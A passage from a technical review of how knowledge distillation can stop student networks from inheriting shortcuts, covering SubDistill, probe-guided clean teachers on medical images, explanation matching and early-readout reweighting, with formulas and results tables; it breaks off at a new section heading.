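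The student always learned the hard task if the easy cue was missing from some examples, and never did if every example had it. Learning took more training steps as the examples without the cue became rarer. The result was the same for a simple feed-forward network and a small transformer. This matches the toy example, where a few conflicts are enough to determine the best weights at *a* = 1, but only those few examples push the shortcut's weight down. In practice, training may stop before they have had much effect.

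Wu and colleagues conclude that two networks can produce the same outputs on one dataset while using different features. As a stricter test, they propose changing one aspect of the input, such as the background, and checking whether teacher and student still agree. They also warn that their results may not carry over to other kinds of data, and bit strings are very different from medical images.

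Cheng and colleagues found a related pattern on more realistic data when they distilled language and image models, already treated for shortcuts, into smaller ones. The students generally agreed with their teachers on data resembling the training set, but often disagreed on data where the shortcuts fail, and they tended to be more biased than their teachers. This is weaker evidence for the argument because the teachers were not fully clean, so the students may have inherited some of the bias.

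### Why real outputs give the student a little more information

The teacher in the toy example is equally confident about every image. A real teacher's confidence varies from image to image, and a student cannot predict that variation from a shortcut that depends only on the label.

Suppose a teacher chooses between two kinds of bird. It gives a clear photograph a score of 8 and a blurred one a score of 4, which correspond to probabilities of 99.97% and 98.2%. If a shortcut looks the same in both photographs, a student that reads only the shortcut must give both the same probability, so it can't match the teacher exactly. Its best choice is 99.1%, where the average divergence from the teacher is only about 0.006, so training does little to push the student towards using the bird instead. At a temperature *T* of 4, the teacher's probabilities become 88% and 73%. The same student's loss, multiplied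 by *T*², is then about 0.29, which is about fifty times higher.

This variation may explain why output distillation sometimes works even when the shortcut is perfectly reliable. In the digit experiment where a grey patch reveals the label, Zhang and colleagues also tried output distillation from a teacher trained on a clean tenth of the data. The student scored 96.8% on the permuted digits, compared with 81.9% for the untreated network. But the method was unreliable on the X-rays with text tags, where one type of student fell from 0.985 on contaminated images to 0.718 after the tags were swapped, while two other types lost less than 0.02.

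### Matching the layers as well

The teacher's internal activations vary from image to image much more than its outputs do. Two cranes may both get a probability near 100%, yet differ in pose, lighting and plumage, and the middle layers respond to all of these. A student that reads only a shortcut can reproduce the average activations for each class but not the differences within it. Layer-wise distillation makes the student match these activations too:

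loss = output loss + Σ *λ_l* × ‖*a_S* − *a_T*‖²

The sum runs over chosen pairs of layers. For each pair *l*, *a_S* and *a_T* are the student's and the teacher's activations for the same image, and *λ_l* is the pair's weight in the sum.

The subtraction requires both layers to produce the same number of activations, and they usually don't. *FitNets* (2014), which introduced this kind of guidance under the name "hints", added a small module to the student's layer to give its output the right size. Such a module is now called an *adapter*. The simplest is a linear map, which replaces *a_S* in the formula with *W·a_S* + *b*. If the student's layer has 24 activations and the teacher's has 512, *W* is a 512 × 24 table of weights, learned along with the student.

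Boland and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing probe outputs instead of raw activations. The probes in both networks output probabilities for the same labels, so the sizes always match. The student's loss adds up the divergences between corresponding probes and between the two networks' final outputs. After every pass through the data, they freeze the student and retrain its probes to keep up with its changing activations.

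A student trained to match a clean teacher's raw activations through an adapter can still learn a shortcut in two ways. First, the teacher may detect the shortcut without using it. A network trained on ordinary photographs will respond to the edges of a digit pasted into a corner, even if the digit doesn't affect which bird it recognises. A student that copies all these activations also copies the response to the digit, and its later layers can then use that response.

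Second, the adapter can hide a mismatch between the student and the teacher. Suppose a student's layer has two activations, one for the bird's beak and another, ten times stronger, for the digit. The adapter can multiply the beak activation by ten and the digit activation by zero to match the teacher perfectly. But the student's next layer receives the unadapted activations, in which the digit still dominates.

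### How SubDistill restricts the match

Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) introduced SubDistill, a layer-wise method that addresses both points, in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*. They designed it for a different problem, in which a small student needs only part of what a large teacher can do, such as telling apart five of its 1,000 classes.

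SubDistill first looks for the part of the teacher's activations that matters for the task. For each image, it measures the teacher's margin between its first and second choices:

Δ = log [ P(first choice) / P(second choice) ]

It then calculates the gradient *g* of this margin with respect to the activations at a given layer. An activation with a large gradient has a strong effect on the teacher's decision. Multiplying each activation's deviation from its average by its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the activation contributes to the margin.

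SubDistill then finds a small set of directions in activation space that captures as much of this contribution as possible. The number of directions, *K*, equals the number of activations in the student's layer. The directions are at right angles to one another and form the columns of a matrix *U*. A direction that responds only to a pasted digit should contribute nothing, because the teacher's choice of bird doesn't depend on the digit. But it can still be selected, because SubDistill keeps the calculation stable by also giving some credit to directions along which the activations or the gradients are large, whether or not they contribute to the margin.

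The loss at each layer then compares the student with the selected part of the teacher:

layer loss = average of ‖*V*(*a_S* − *μ_S*) − *Uᵀ*(*a_T* − *μ_T*)‖²

Here *μ_S* and *μ_T* are the average activations of the student and teacher, and *Uᵀ* reduces the teacher's activations to the *K* selected directions. The adapter *V* can only rotate or reflect the student's activations. It can't amplify a weak beak signal or delete a strong digit signal to make the student match the teacher. If the loss reaches zero, the student's activations are a rotated or reflected copy of the selected part of the teacher's, with none left over to represent anything else. SubDistill also divides each layer's loss by the size of the teacher's selected activations, so all layers count equally.

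Subtracting the averages makes training easier. If activations have a large average, the loss changes steeply in one direction and very slowly in others, and gradient descent works poorly on such losses. In experiments on clean images, Chormai and colleagues removed the parts of SubDistill one at a time. Training without subtracting the student's average lowered accuracy the most on all six tasks, by as much as 13 percentage points. Replacing the task-relevant directions with the directions of greatest variation changed accuracy by at most two points and improved it on one task.

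### A test with wading birds and pasted digits

Chormai and colleagues' study of subtask distillation under spurious correlation tested whether such a student can resist a shortcut. The student had to classify photographs of spoonbills, flamingos, cranes, limpkins and bustards. The shortcut was the pasted digit described earlier, which sat in a corner and covered a sixteenth of the image. The digit matched the species in training and was random in the test set.

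The teachers were large image models trained on ordinary photographs, so they would not have learned to associate a digit with a bird. The three teacher-student pairs were a standard network with a narrower version of itself, a very large network with one built for mobile phones, and a vision transformer with a compact transformer-based model.

The *contamination rate* is the share of images with a digit, in both the training and the test data. It differs from prevalence because every digit in the training data matches the bird. At 50%, the student has to learn something about birds to classify the half of the training images that have no digit. At 100%, it can classify every training image from the digit alone.

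The team compared output distillation with four layer-wise methods: SubDistill, attention transfer, VID and VKD. Attention transfer matches maps of where each layer responds most strongly. VID maximises the information that the student's activations carry about the teacher's. VKD, like SubDistill, uses adapters that cannot stretch or delete signals. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

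| Pair and contamination rate | Teacher | Output distillation | Best of attention transfer, VID and VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → narrow ResNet18, 0% | 98.0 | 90.8 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| The same pair, 50% | 97.6 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| The same pair, 100% | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4, 0% | 98.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| The same pair, 50% | 98.0 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
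| The same pair, 100% | 98.4 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 → EfficientFormerV2, 0% | 99.6 | 91.9 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| The same pair, 50% | 99.6 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 92.1 |
| The same pair, 100% | 99.6 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

At 100% contamination, a student that followed only the digit would score 20%, because a random digit matches the bird one time in five. With the transformer pair, the student trained by output distillation scored 24.0%, although its teacher scored 99.6%. This method trained the student only on the teacher's outputs (*a* = 1), so the labels did not cause the low score. The result is expected from the argument about matching outputs when features never conflict.

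The figures for 50% overstate how well the students resist the shortcut, because half the test images have no digit either. Output distillation scored 62.7% with the second pair. If that student matched the one trained on clean data on images without a digit, it got only about 35% of the images with a digit right. Having to recognise birds without a digit in half the images did not stop it from following the digit in the rest.

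Layer-wise matching was not enough by itself to improve on output distillation. With the second pair at 100%, attention transfer, VID and VKD all scored slightly below it. SubDistill scored far above every other method at 100%, but it fell short of its own clean result by 7 points with the first pair, 30 with the second and 38 with the third. Chormai and colleagues describe its performance as remaining high, which is fair for the first pair but overstates the result for a student that scored 58.3% after learning from a teacher that scored 99.6%.

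Two further checks suggest that the SubDistill student does better because it uses the birds. The team plotted the final activations of the first pair's students after training at 100% contamination. Images grouped mainly by digit in the output-distilled student, but by species in the SubDistill student and the teacher. The team also replaced the digit or blanked out other parts of the image. Of the students it examined, only the SubDistill student depended on roughly the same parts as the teacher.

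It is less clear which part of SubDistill is responsible. Chormai and colleagues credit its close alignment of student and teacher, but VKD restricts its adapters in a similar way and still failed, so that restriction cannot be enough. Selecting task-relevant directions could explain the result, since it should leave the digit out, but that step made little difference in the experiments on clean images. Settling the question would require removing the parts one at a time in experiments on contaminated data.

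The validation images, with their random digits, also helped the layer-wise methods somewhat more than output distillation, which has no layer weight *λ* to choose and could use them only to decide when to stop training. This doesn't explain SubDistill's lead over the other layer-wise methods, which had the same advantage. The study has no student trained on labels alone, so it doesn't show whether output distillation was any better than ordinary training.

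### Matching the reasons for an output

Another approach is to train the student to reproduce the teacher's explanations, as in *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024). Each explanation is a map of how much each part of an image contributed to the teacher's output. If the shortcut contributed nothing, a student with the same explanations can't rely on it either.

In the toy example, this resolves the tie. One simple explanation is the gradient of the score with respect to each feature, which equals that feature's weight. The teacher's weights are 2.2 for *c* and 0 for *s*. A student that uses only *s* gives the same outputs, but its weights are 0 and 2.2, so its explanation differs from the teacher's on every image, even though the features never conflict.

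In practice, this depends on how well the explanation captures what the network does. In their bit-string task, Wu and colleagues also tried matching gradients with respect to the input. The students learned the hard task faster, but still only if some examples lacked the easy cue.

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) trains the student to match the fully trained teacher and to differ from a copy of the teacher saved early in training, on the assumption that networks learn shortcuts first. The method gave higher accuracy on clean images than standard distillation in 12 of 13 teacher-student pairs, but this doesn't measure how much the student relies on a shortcut. The assumption fails if the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut.

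### Adding the missing conflicts

If output distillation fails because the features never conflict, adding conflicting images should help. Popp, Laube and colleagues tested this in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), using CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, as the teacher. The student trained only on the teacher's output probabilities. In one task, its training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. In another, it predicted a gender label for celebrities, and its training set contained only young blond women and older non-blond men.

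The teacher's worst-group accuracy was 93.8% on the bird images and 91.9% on the celebrity images, while the student's was 13.0% and 53.4%. Training on the labels alone gave about 58% on the celebrity images, so the robust teacher brought no clear benefit for the worst group there. As expected, the student and teacher disagreed mostly on test images from groups missing from the training data, which made up 94% of the disagreements on birds and 96% on celebrities.

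Popp and colleagues then used these disagreements to create new training images. They started from real photographs and adjusted them with an image generator to minimise:

(student's probability for the chosen label)² + (1 − teacher's probability for it)²

The result is an image that the teacher classifies confidently and the student gets wrong, such as a landbird standing in water. The disagreement between the two models reveals the shortcut, so nobody has to identify it beforehand. A new student trained on a mixture of real and generated images reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on the bird images and 88.2% on the celebrity images.

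The method nearly closed the gap to the teacher on celebrities but not on birds. Stronger standard changes to the photographs, including blending pairs of them, achieved part of the gain without a generator, raising the figure for birds to 37.2%. Combining these changes with generated images raised it to 51.6%.

Real conflicting images would avoid the generator's errors. They don't need labels either, since Hinton and colleagues note that a student can learn from entirely unlabelled data when the teacher supplies the targets. If nearly all of a hospital's labelled X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain, the hospital could add unlabelled X-rays of patients who had a drain fitted for another reason. The student would learn from the teacher's predictions on these X-rays, so those predictions must be correct, even though the teacher's small, clean training set may not include such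 patients.

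## How clean, how large and how closely followed must the teacher be?

Someone has to pick a clean teacher's training images by hand, so the method is practical only if a small set is enough. Boland and colleagues tested how small the set can be and which teachers work, using chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and artificial brain scans.

### A teacher trained on a fifth of the images

The X-ray task was to detect a pneumothorax, using 2,914 training images, half of them from patients who had one. The skin task was to distinguish melanoma and one other kind of growth from ordinary moles, using 1,120 images. The team added artificial shortcuts to both sets: faint noise over the whole image, or a small square in either a fixed or a random place. The noise imitates traces left by scanners and imaging settings, and the squares imitate hospital tags and medical devices.

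The teacher trained on a clean fifth of the images (about 580 X-rays or 224 skin photographs). The student trained on the other four-fifths, which contained the shortcut. Both were ResNet-18 networks, a standard design with 18 layers.

As explained earlier, the student matches the outputs of the teacher's probes as well as its final output. Each probe averages a layer's activations over the image and passes the averages to one linear layer, which predicts the disease. The full loss is:

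loss = cross-entropy(label, student) + divergence(final outputs) + Σ divergence(probes at layer *l*)

All the terms have equal weight. The table gives the gap in true positive rate between sick patients with and without the shortcut, at 100% prevalence. The third column of figures gives the result for the best of four methods that alter the training images, for example by rotating them, blanking out parts or blending pairs.

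| Images and shortcut | Trained on clean data | Ordinary training | Best image-altering method | Clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.131 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.377 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.079 |
| X-rays, moving square | 0.015 | 0.991 | 0.126 | 0.035 |
| Skin, noise | 0.409 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.068 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.056 | 0.777 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
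| Skin, moving square | 0.050 | 0.844 | 0.116 | 0.074 |

With the fixed square on X-rays, the clean teacher cut the gap from 1.000, the largest possible, to 0.079. The student still distinguished sick patients from healthy ones rather than giving everyone the same diagnosis. On X-rays where the square was equally common in both groups, its AUC was 0.747, against 0.533 for ordinary training and 0.755 for a network trained on clean data.

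The student's advantage over competing methods is largest when the shortcut is perfectly reliable. At 75% prevalence, the student's gap for the moving square on X-rays was 0.061, while pasting patches from other images into the training images gave a slightly smaller gap of 0.055. Boland and colleagues ran the competing methods at their recommended settings, without tuning them to these data.

Noise on X-rays was the hardest case. As the prevalence fell from 100% to 75%, the gap under ordinary training shrank from 1.000 to 0.445, while the student's stayed between 0.348 and 0.377. If the student were still learning that noise means disease, a weaker correlation should have shrunk its gap too. The student may instead be copying errors from the teacher, which was trained without noise but has to make predictions on noisy images. The skin lesion results don't fit this explanation, because noise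 caused a large gap in the network trained on clean data (0.409) but a small one in the student (0.068).

The results tables don't include the teacher itself, so they don't show whether the student learned anything from its larger dataset that the teacher hadn't already learned from a fifth of the images. They also leave out a network trained on the labels of the clean and biased images together, which would show how much the clean images help without a teacher.

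The method also worked with two shortcuts at once, one tied to the sick patients and the other to the healthy ones. It beat Just Train Twice and GroupDRO, which uses group labels to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest. On the artificial brain scans, where the shortcut was a subtle change of shape, the student still had a significantly larger gap than a network trained on clean scans.

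### Following the teacher at several layers

Boland and colleagues varied how many of the student's 17 intermediate layers received guidance, but always guided the final output. The table again shows the gap in true positive rate at 100% prevalence.

| Guidance from the teacher | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | X-rays, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
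| None (ordinary training) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| Output only | 0.831 | 0.662 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| Output and 5 layers | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| Output and 17 layers | 0.272 | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.091 | 0.041 |

The table here omits the paper's figures for the moving square on skin lesions. They are identical to those for X-rays and conflict with the paper's other tables, so they are probably a copying error.

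Guiding only the student's output reduced the gap but left it between 0.42 and 0.83. Guiding five layers as well removed most of the remaining gap, and guiding all 17 helped little more. On skin lesions with the moving square, guiding five layers gave a better AUC than guiding 17 (0.807 versus 0.754), perhaps because the student had more freedom to learn from its own data.

At each pass through the data, the team drew five layers at random from the student and five from the teacher, and paired them in order of depth. Over many passes, nearly every layer of the student would have received some guidance. The result shows that a student doesn't need guidance at every layer at once, but not whether five fixed layers would be enough or which five to choose.

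The depth at which a shortcut appears may partly explain the pattern. The probes showed extreme overconfidence in the earliest layers for noise, but only in later layers for squares. Output guidance acts on the early layers only indirectly, through all the layers after them, and it worked worst against noise. But depth can't explain everything, because output guidance also left a much larger gap for the fixed square than for the moving one, even though both appear in later layers.

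A probe shows where the label is easy to predict from a network's activations, but the shortcut may do its damage in other layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data to measure how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean test data. The loss was spread through the whole network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the core feature. If so, guiding only the layers where a shortcut first appears would not address the forgetting in deep layers. The pattern also varied enough between datasets and network designs that the choice of layers depends on both.

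### How much weight the teacher gets

Guiding more layers also gives the teacher more weight in the student's loss. With five guided layers, the loss has six terms that compare the student with the teacher and one that compares it with the labels. With output guidance alone, it has one of each. This equal split corresponds to *a* = 0.5 in the earlier toy example, which was too low to remove the shortcut.

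The relative weight on labels and teacher also matters in real networks. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, trained small students on the outputs of larger teachers made robust with GroupDRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 33.8% with ordinary training, 67.9% with equal weight on labels and teacher, and 84.9% with no weight on the labels. On CelebA, the figures were 44.1%, 62.0% and 84.4%. Adding the teacher therefore raised worst-group accuracy by 34.1 points on Waterbirds and 17.9 on CelebA, and dropping the labels raised it by a further 17.0 and 22.4 points.

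Part of the benefit that Boland and colleagues attribute to the layers could therefore come from the teacher's greater total weight. Dropping the labels might help on their X-rays even at 100% prevalence. Networks trained on clean X-rays reach an AUC of only about 0.75, so the teacher's outputs must often differ from the labels. The shortcut always matches the label, so it can't reproduce the teacher's outputs when they differ. Training a student on the teacher's outputs alone would push it toward using the lungs, but the paper doesn't test this.

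Extra weight probably doesn't explain everything. Chormai and colleagues also trained their output-distilled students without labels, and those students still relied on the pasted digits. Their teachers were right almost every time, so the students had few disagreements to learn from.

### Small and imperfect teaching sets

On skin lesions, Boland and colleagues cut the teacher's share of the data from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, or 56 images. Even with the smallest set, the teacher substantially reduced the student's gap compared with ordinary training. More teaching data reduced the gap further and improved the AUC.

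The clean images can also come from another hospital. The team used teachers trained on X-rays from one institution to guide students trained on X-rays from another, with the shortcut at 95% prevalence. The students relied less on the shortcut, but this approach required more data. A teacher trained on about 400 images from elsewhere produced a worse student than one trained on a smaller set from the student's own institution. With very little data, ResNet-18 teachers did badly on the other institution's images, but the deeper ResNet-34 did better.

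The problem is harder when the teaching set is thought to be clean but is not. To imitate this, the team added the shortcut to 5%, 10% or 15% of the sick patients' X-rays in the teacher's data and to none of the healthy patients'. At 5%, that was about 15 images. The shortcut's prevalence in the student's data was 85%.

With the moving square, the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data, even when 15% of the teacher's sick patients had the square. With noise or the fixed square, the student became noticeably worse when only 5% of them were marked. A few marked images can cause this drop because the mark never appears on a healthy patient in the teacher's data, so it is a rare but perfect sign of disease. If the teacher learns to rely on the mark, its outputs support the shortcut on the many marked images in the student's data.

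Boland and colleagues attribute the difference between the marks to what Hermann and colleagues call availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature. Noise and a fixed square are easier to extract than a moving square. The practical advice is to remove the most easily identifiable marks first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. But a mark that is easy for a network to detect can be hard for a person to see. The noise was one of the two shortcuts that did harm at 5%, yet it was so faint that the team had to exaggerate it in the paper's illustration, so someone checking images by eye could miss it.

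### Small teachers and general-purpose teachers

A large network can overfit when it has only a few clean images, so Boland and colleagues also tried simpler teachers. A ResNet-18 taught by AlexNet, an older design with eight layers, reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.75 on X-rays, depending on which shortcut they contained, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 after ordinary training. A DenseNet-121 taught by a ResNet-18 reached 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.50 to 0.53. The team reports only AUC for these pairs, not gaps in true positive rate.

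"Small" here means fewer layers. AlexNet has about five times as many weights as ResNet-18, and DenseNet-121 has fewer than ResNet-18. The experiment shows that a shallow, dated design can guide a deeper one, but it is weaker evidence about teachers with few weights.

A teacher also needs some training on the task. The team tested a ResNet-18 teacher trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For the fixed square, it left a gap of 0.239 on X-rays, compared with 0.079 for the specialist teacher, and 0.318 on skin lesions, compared with 0.038. The student's AUC was lower than with the specialist for every shortcut, for example 0.660 instead of 0.747 for the fixed square on X-rays. For noise on X-rays, the general teacher left a smaller gap than the specialist, 0.285 compared with 0.377, but the AUC was still lower.

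Even so, the general teacher did far better than ordinary training without a teacher, which gave gaps of 0.777 to 1.000. Some of the benefit may therefore depend little on medical knowledge. A version with no teacher, which only discourages confident predictions at the probes, also reduced the gaps.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed how the make-up of the datasets affects what a pre-trained student can gain by learning from a weaker teacher's outputs. In their model, a minority of the examples goes against the shortcut. If this minority makes up the same share of the teacher's and student's datasets, the student always outperforms its teacher, given enough data. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and the student can fail to outperform the teacher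 even with unlimited data.

A clean teacher has, by design, a much larger share of examples that go against the shortcut than the student does. If the teacher's share is 50% and the student's is 5%, the squared difference is 0.45², or about 0.20. If the teacher's share is 10%, it is 0.0025. The result concerns the student's improvement over its teacher, and a biased teacher is a worse starting point, so the smaller difference doesn't make a biased teacher preferable. The larger difference suggests that a student may learn little from its extra images beyond what a clean teacher provides. The teacher scores missing from Boland and colleagues' tables would help to settle this.

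The proof covers only regression on fixed pre-trained features. Experiments on Waterbirds and other image datasets supported its conclusion. When the shares differed greatly, Liu and colleagues improved the student by retraining it on the examples it was most confident about. This required no group labels.

### Teachers that learned from the same biased data

Cheng and colleagues found much less benefit from a teacher. They tested two sentence-pair tasks, MNLI and detecting duplicate questions, and two image tasks, Waterbirds and CelebA. They used BERT and T5 models for text and ResNet and ViT models for images, each in five sizes. The BERT models ranged from 2 to 24 layers.

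The researchers compared ordinary training and eight methods meant to counter shortcuts. One of the eight trains a deliberately weak model to pick up the shortcuts, then uses it to adjust the main model's training. Another retrains only a network's last layer. For each of the nine methods, they trained a teacher and distilled it into students of the same size or smaller, using the same method during distillation. The students mainly matched the teacher's outputs.

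On average, the students' accuracy was 5.1 percentage points below their teachers' on in-domain data and 7.3 points below on out-of-domain data. Larger teachers did not reliably help. For the smallest students with ordinary training, using the next size up from a medium teacher widened the reported spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students learned best from teachers close to their own size. Chormai and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the student least affected by the pasted digits was a narrower version of its teacher.

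Most students were smaller than their teachers, so their lower scores could come from their size, from distillation or from both. The study also compared students with same-sized models trained without a teacher, and the two groups differed by only 0.7 points on average on out-of-domain data. The students' lower scores therefore seem to come mostly from their size, with the teacher making little difference.

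Cheng and colleagues also compared activations inside teachers and students. The students' early, middle and late layers resembled the teachers' corresponding layers on in-domain data, but the middle and late layers matched less well on out-of-domain data. This is consistent with the benefit Boland and colleagues got from guiding the layers.

The two studies differ in their teachers' training data as well as in the number of layers they match. Boland and colleagues' teacher learned from images without the shortcut, so it provided information that was missing from the student's biased data. Cheng and colleagues' teachers learned from the same biased data as their students, with the same method against shortcuts, so they had little to add. The results are compatible because distillation can pass on clean information from a teacher but does not create it.

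Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to improve the transfer. The first trains the teacher and student on better data. The text set is generated and filtered to contain fewer shortcuts, and the image set has groups of equal size. The second distils in steps, from each model size to the next smaller one. The third starts the student with weights copied from the teacher. The table shows how far the students still fell short, in percentage points.

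| Method | In-domain shortfall | Out-of-domain shortfall | Difference in spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Distilling in steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Copied weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The spurious gap can't change by more than the sum of the changes in the two accuracies. Every figure in the last column exceeds that sum, so the column probably covers a different set of models or contains an error. The out-of-domain shortfall is a more reliable measure. Better data reduced it most, by 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 for distilling in steps and 0.8 for copying weights. But someone who can remove the shortcut from the student's data has much less need of a clean teacher.

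### Copying the teacher's explanations

To train a student on its teacher's explanations, Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the network's score for one label and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Activation *j* receives:

R_j = Σ_i [ a_j·w_ji / (z_i ± ε) ] × R_i

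Here *a_j* is the activation, *w_ji* is its weight in unit *i* of the next layer, *z_i* is that unit's total input and *R_i* is the unit's share. If three-quarters of a unit's input comes from a bird's beak and a quarter from a pasted digit, the unit's share is divided between them in the same ratio. The small constant *ε* has the same sign as *z_i* and prevents division by numbers close to zero.

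The student's loss is the difference between its map and the teacher's, relative to the size of the two maps and averaged over several resolutions. For half of the images, the maps explain the teacher's predicted label. For the rest, they explain another label chosen at random, so the student is also trained to rule out labels on the same basis as the teacher. The basic version uses no label loss.

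Bassi and colleagues tested this on three artificial shortcuts at 100% prevalence: the colour of handwritten digits, ties worn by two breeds of dog, and the backgrounds behind everyday objects. Each cell of the table gives two accuracies in per cent, first with the shortcut as in training and then with the shortcuts reassigned to mislead the network.

| Training | Coloured digits | Dogs with ties | Objects on backgrounds |
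|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 / 0.2 | 92.1 / 62.4 | 73.4 / 9.8 |
| Matching outputs | 100 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 75.2 | 84.7 / 52.4 |
| Matching features | 99.9 / 85.1 | 51.5 / 53.5 | 80.3 / 65.2 |
| Matching LRP maps | 99.2 / 98.3 | 79.2 / 77.2 | 73.6 / 69.2 |
| Teacher | 98.6 / 98.7 | 96.0 / 96.0 | 71.4 / 71.4 |

On digits and objects, the student that matched LRP maps came close to its teacher. The dog results are weaker evidence. The scores are consistent with a test set of about 100 images, so this student's lead over the one that matched outputs is about two images, and both were far below the teacher. Here the team also trained the last layer of the LRP student to match the teacher's outputs, because it had difficulty learning from the explanations alone.

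Output matching did much better on the digits than on the wading birds, although both tests had the shortcut in every training image and used no label loss. However, this result depended on the learning rate. When Bassi and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.001, the drop in accuracy after reassignment grew from 12.7 to 37.5 points for output matching, but stayed at about one point for LRP maps. Without unbiased validation data, a practitioner could not tell which learning rate was better.

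The type of explanation the student matches also matters. A student that matched input gradients classified only 28.1% of the objects correctly, even against familiar backgrounds, because these gradients are noisy in large networks and the training didn't converge well.

The objects experiment also offers an alternative to a clean teaching set. The team replaced the background of every image with random noise and trained the teacher on these cleaned images. During distillation, the teacher received the cleaned images while the student received the originals. The teacher was not robust, and its accuracy fell to about 15% on the original images, but it only had to do well on the cleaned ones. This approach requires a way to remove the shortcut from each training image without changing anything else.

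### Giving more weight to early mistakes

Tiwari and colleagues still trained the student on the teacher's outputs but changed how much each example counts. They attached a small classifier to an early layer of the student. Because shortcuts are often simple, this classifier's predictions, or *early readouts*, tend to follow them. After one pass through Waterbirds, the earliest readouts misclassified nearly all of the birds on the wrong background, but also many other birds, so only about 10 to 20% of the mistakes came from the rare groups.

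Confidence helps to separate them, because the readouts were more confident in their mistakes on the rare groups. An example that the readout classifies correctly has a weight of 1. For a mistake, the weight is:

weight = exp(*β* × *m*^*α*)

Here *m* is the difference between the readout's two highest probabilities, and *α* and *β* are settings. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 4, for instance, a low-confidence mistake with *m* = 0.1 gets a weight of about 1.5, and a high-confidence one with *m* = 0.9 gets about 37. The weight multiplies the loss for matching the teacher, and the team updates it after every pass.

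Early readouts raised worst-group accuracy from 84.9% to 89.8% on Waterbirds and from 84.4% to 89.6% on CelebA, compared with output distillation that also ignored the labels. The teachers scored 91.4% and 90.0%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.0% to 78.9%, but the student trained by plain distillation had an average accuracy of only 57.3%, against the teacher's 81.4%, so it may simply have trained badly. A competing method that gives the student the teacher's last layer and puts more weight on examples that another network gets wrong reached 77.9% on MNLI and 89.5% on CelebA, almost the same as early readouts.

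The method doesn't need group labels for the student's training data, but training the teacher and choosing the settings both used group labels. The method also depends on training examples that contradict the shortcut. When the shortcut's prevalence is 100%, a readout that follows it is right about every training image, so every weight stays at 1 and the method becomes plain output distillation.

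*Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2024) describes the *feature sieve*, a related method that needs no teacher. It alternates between training a readout on an early layer and changing that layer until the readout can no longer predict the label. This forces the network to learn more complex features. The method improved accuracy by up to 11% over the nearest competitor on several image benchmarks. However, the sieve could also erase the core feature if that feature is simple.

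### Moving away from the teacher's early state

In *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (August 2026), the early copy of the teacher that the student learns to avoid comes from 15% of the way through the teacher's training. For each image, the method subtracts the final teacher's activations in the last layer before the output from the early copy's:

Δ*h* = *h*_early − *h*_final

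It then finds the four directions in activation space along which these differences are largest and treats them as shortcut directions. One loss penalises the student when more than a tenth of its activation vector's length lies along these directions. A second loss moves the student's activations for each image towards those of the final teacher and away from those of the early copy. The student also learns from the labels and the teacher's outputs.

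The method's gains over standard distillation were modest, at most 1.33 percentage points on the main benchmark, which has 100 classes of small images. The method did slightly worse than standard distillation with the most compressed student, which had a sixth of its teacher's weights. The paper suggests that such a small network may need simple cues because it lacks the capacity to replace them.

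On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, the method had the lowest error of the methods compared for three of six teacher-student pairs, and a higher error than standard distillation for one. On images with altered texture, its accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 48.1% for standard distillation. None of these tests includes a planted shortcut with a known correlation to the label.

The student's activations point away from Δ*h*, with an average cosine of −0.36, compared with 0.00 for standard distillation. The training loss rewards this, so the result shows that the training worked as intended, but not that Δ*h* represents a shortcut.

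The difference between the early and final copies of the teacher may not contain the shortcut in the cases that matter most here. If the shortcut always predicts the label in the teacher's training data, nothing in training makes the teacher drop it, so the difference may miss it. If the teacher learns from clean data, neither copy has learned to use the shortcut, so the difference may also miss it. The method is best suited to cues that a teacher uses early in training and later stops using.

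## How does a penalty on activations work when the shortcut's location is known?

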